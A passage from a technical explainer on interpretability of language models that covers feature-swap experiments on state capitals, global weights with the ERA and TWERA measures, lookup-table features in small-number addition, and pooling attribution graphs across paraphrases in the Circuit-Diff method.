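The percentages are the share of pairs in which the model gave the new answer. The best setting is the most successful of seven combinations of feature groups, and pairs that failed at first also got a separate search for the right strength. A figure of 72.8% therefore means that at least one setting worked for that share of pairs, and choosing one setting in advance would work much less often. The random features were tested with a strength search and three attempts, but not with the same seven combinations. A smaller experiment, with Dallas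 always as the target, suggests that the extra attempts don't explain the difference. It tested all seven combinations both on features from a human-labelled graph and on the same features with their labels shuffled. The correctly labelled features succeeded for 38 of 49 other states, and the shuffled ones succeeded for none.

Removing the old answer is much easier than producing a new one. At the default setting, random features removed the original capital in 83% of cases, and labelled features removed it in 93%. An experiment that only suppresses an answer is therefore weak evidence that the suppressed features represent it.

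These results partly support the reply about reusable parts. The swaps show that features found on one prompt can have the expected effect on another when a researcher activates them, but they don't test when the model would activate those features itself. If a feature's input comes from another position, whether it activates depends on where the heads attend.

The labels are less reliable than the effects. The graphs for Dallas and Oakland share 148 features, and 29 of those were in different supernodes. Fifteen of these were labeled "Say (Austin)" in the first graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the second. Someone with only the Dallas graph would have concluded that these features promote "Austin". They more likely represent something general, such as being about to name a capital, but the Dallas probes couldn't reveal this because none of them included a question about another state.

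The two graphs' 148 common features are 56% of all the features in either graph, compared with an average of 46.5% for pairs of states and averages between 29% and 36% for the other three types of fact. The average for states seems to measure overlap between different states, not between phrasings of the same question as the paper says, because it covers 1,225 pairs, the number of ways to pair 50 states. This overlap falls from 54% in the early layers to 29% in the late ones, where the model produces the particular answer.

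An OV connection applies to other prompts in a more limited way, as the banana example showed. A researcher can use it to tell what a head will copy if the head attends to the same kind of position again, but the QK circuit determines whether the head attends there.

### Global weights and interference

Researchers can also look for general connections in the weights, without starting from a prompt. The simplest candidate is the virtual weight $V_{st}$ from the residual-direct part of an edge. Ameisen and colleagues call these prompt-independent connections global weights. In principle, they give a wiring diagram of the whole replacement model, although the original model may be wired differently.

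The main problem is interference, the large virtual weights between features that are never active together. To reduce it, Ameisen and colleagues combine each virtual weight with statistics about which features are active at the same time. One version, the expected residual attribution (ERA), is the average contribution of the source over many texts, counting only the positions where the target is active:

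$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}$$

Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's label, so the researchers prefer a version that gives more weight to positions where the target is strongly active. They call it target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

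The fraction is a weighted average of the source's activation, in which each position counts in proportion to how active the target is there. Four invented sources for one target show what the measure does well and badly:

| Source | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active with the target | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Often active with the target | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
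| Very strongly active with the target | 0.05 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Always prevents the target from activating | −3.0 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA removes the first source, as intended. Ameisen and colleagues found that many more connections made sense when they reordered them by TWERA. For a feature that promotes the names of games, the top connections still included a similar feature and one for Ultimate frisbee, while many unrelated connections dropped out.

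The third source is less reassuring. It ranks first despite its tiny virtual weight because its activation is so large. The researchers saw many cases like this and concluded that TWERA not only removes interference but also relies heavily on which features happen to occur together.

TWERA misses the fourth source completely, even though it has the strongest real effect, because a source that always keeps the target inactive is never active alongside it. The features for well-known people that suppress "can't answer" features are a likely example, so a general account built from TWERA could leave out part of why a model answers at all.

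Both averages use only the residual-direct part of an edge and compare activations at the same position, so neither includes influence through attention. In the graph about Michael Jordan, features at "Jordan" have direct edges through attention heads to the output at the end of the prompt. Two features that are active only at these separate positions would have a TWERA of zero, however much information the heads carried between them.

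Including average attention weights would assign a number to these connections, but readers still couldn't tell from it when the connections matter. If the toy head's two prompts were equally common, the average input from the source would be (2.64 + 0.36) / 2 = 1.50. That is wrong for both prompts, and it does not show that a competing position explains the difference between them.

### Ten thousand sums

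Global weights have worked best on small-number addition. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activation on a grid with one number on each axis, so each plot shows exactly which of these prompts activate the feature. A feature for the sum appears as a diagonal stripe, and a feature that depends on the last digits of the two numbers appears as a regular pattern of dots.

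They then kept only the features active on at least 10 of the prompts and examined the virtual weights between them. This removed much of the interference, and most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for one of the numbers being added connect to lookup-table features, which represent combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. These connect to features for properties of the sum. For example, a feature for answers ending in 5 receives input from the lookup-table features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". The graph for 36 + 59 had shown one case of this arrangement, and the virtual weights showed that it extends to other sums.

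Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the model needs lookup-table features. Suppose a feature gets its input directly from features for the two numbers. Its input $h(x,y)$ is then a part that depends on $x$, plus a part that depends on $y$, plus a constant. It follows that

$$h(1,4)+h(2,3)=h(1,3)+h(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the sum isn't 5. The model therefore needs a step between copying the numbers and representing their sum.

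This argument covers every sum, so it supports a claim about a type. But it is exact only if the attention weights and normalization denominators stay the same when the numbers change. If a new first number changed how much attention the second one received, the input would no longer divide into two parts.

The fixed format makes constant attention a reasonable approximation. The two numbers always come in the same order around the same symbols, and no other numbers appear. The plots show features active on the "=" sign, after attention has brought information about the numbers there. Most of what the global weights explain therefore happens at that position, where residual-direct connections matter most. The researchers could explain how the model combines the numbers without explaining how its attention heads locate them. In a word problem, the model would first have to work out which numbers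 to use, and the same weights wouldn't show how it did so.

The 10,000 addition prompts also cover every case of the task in this format, so the result doesn't depend on a sample. Few other tasks allow this. In the Gemma study described earlier, addition was also the task on which features recurred far more than neurons, which suggests that it is unusually well suited to an explanation shared across prompts.

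Ameisen and colleagues made sense of some global connections outside arithmetic. For example, features for harmful requests receive global inputs from features for many specific kinds of harm. But the researchers mostly found global connections difficult to understand, and they give interference and missing attention as the likely reasons.

### Pooling graphs from many prompts

Another way to reach a general claim is to build graphs for several prompts and look for what they share. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) describe a way to do this for facts. They edit the model's weights so that it gives a different answer, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They build graphs for the same prompt before and after the edit, using the same transcoder, and treat the features that appear or disappear as related to the fact.

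To avoid relying on a single wording, they propose pooling the results over several paraphrases. In each paraphrase *p*, a feature *i* gets a score $\Phi_i(p)$ for how much its role changed, added up over all positions and divided by the median score for that paraphrase. Features that increase on some paraphrases and decrease on others drop out. For the rest, the pooled score over *m* paraphrases is

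$$\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_p \Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

Setting $\rho = \tfrac12$ favors features that change on many paraphrases, while $\rho = 2$ favors features that change a lot on any one of them. Suppose one feature scores 4 on each of four paraphrases and another scores 16 on one and 0 on the other three. Both average 4. With $\rho = \tfrac12$, the first feature's combined score is 4 and the second's is 1. With $\rho = 2$, they are 4 and 8. Friedman and Song released this tool without evaluating it, so it is still unknown whether the features it selects predict what happens on further paraphrases.

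Their results for single prompts show why a filter is necessary. Across 500 edits, newly appeared features made up 94% of the graph after the edit. After the researchers discarded changes no larger than those the edit typically caused on prompts about other facts, 14% remained. The selected features affect the answer. In 24 edits, changing the top 5% of the newly appeared features raised the new answer more than changing the same number of the graph's most influential features. The method had no clear advantage in suppressing the old answer.

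The method's best evidence on recurrence comes from features that appeared in the results for more than one edit. One, active on text about museums in Paris, ranked highly in exactly the four edits about French facts, so it probably reflects shared knowledge. Another ranked highly in 12 of 25 edits about unrelated facts, and its typical contexts made no sense. It was active on the subject of the sentence, in the layers where the editing method changes the weights, so Friedman and Song suspect that it reflects the edit itself rather than any of the facts.

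Recurrence is therefore evidence of a pattern, but researchers still need to find its cause. A feature could recur because the model uses the same mechanism each time, because every prompt has the same template, or because the method introduces it. Pooling can separate these causes only if the prompts vary in the right way. Fifty prompts like the toy head's first one would all give an edge close to 2.64. Their average would look stable, but it would be wrong for a prompt that contained a strong rival for the head's attention. Pooling examples of the head that stopped attending to years after 1986 would have the same problem if the examples used only earlier years.

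Pooling is more informative when researchers choose prompts that might break the pattern. For the toy head, these prompts would keep the source active but have a different query feature or a stronger rival. Explaining the QK circuit on one prompt would suggest which changes to try. Birardi and Paulo's probes are so far all positive examples of a concept, and they similarly propose near-misses that differ from the original only in a way the model might confuse.

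### From a paraphrase to a new task

If the new prompt is available, building another graph is simplest. Birardi and Paulo report that building, measuring and labelling one takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single GPU. Inference from an existing graph is mostly useful for prompts that nobody has run, and it requires more evidence the more those prompts differ from the original.

1. A paraphrase that keeps the same items in the same order is the safest case. Much of the mechanism may carry over, although GPT-2's circuits were similar across wordings and Pythia's were not. Researchers should check a few paraphrases to see whether the main features are active and whether the important heads attend to the corresponding words. Interventions with attention free to respond should also have similar effects.

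2. A changed entity needs more evidence, even if only one word is different. The features for "Dallas" won't explain an answer about Oakland, so at most the pattern from city to state to capital can carry over. Testing that pattern takes graphs for several entities, with features matched by what they do. The set should include entities that might trigger a different mechanism, such as an unknown person in place of Michael Jordan or a red banana in place of a yellow one. If the heads attend differently, researchers need to explain the attention scores on both sides of the contrast.

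3. In a new format, the model has to find the same information in different places and among different competitors. The old edge weights are then a poor guide, even if many of the same features are active. A claim at this level needs an account of the QK circuits, including competition between positions, that correctly predicts attention in formats the researchers didn't use to develop it. A correct answer isn't enough. Llama still answered most multiple-choice questions correctly when the options came before the question, although it couldn't have marked the correct option while reading it.

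4. For a new task, a single graph can only suggest features or heads that might matter again. The evidence has to come from the new task itself. The part should be active there, changing it should alter the answer in the expected way, and changing comparable parts should not. Researchers have some of this evidence for the concordance and discordance heads, which seem to check both the colours of bananas and the results of sums, but only because they studied both tasks.
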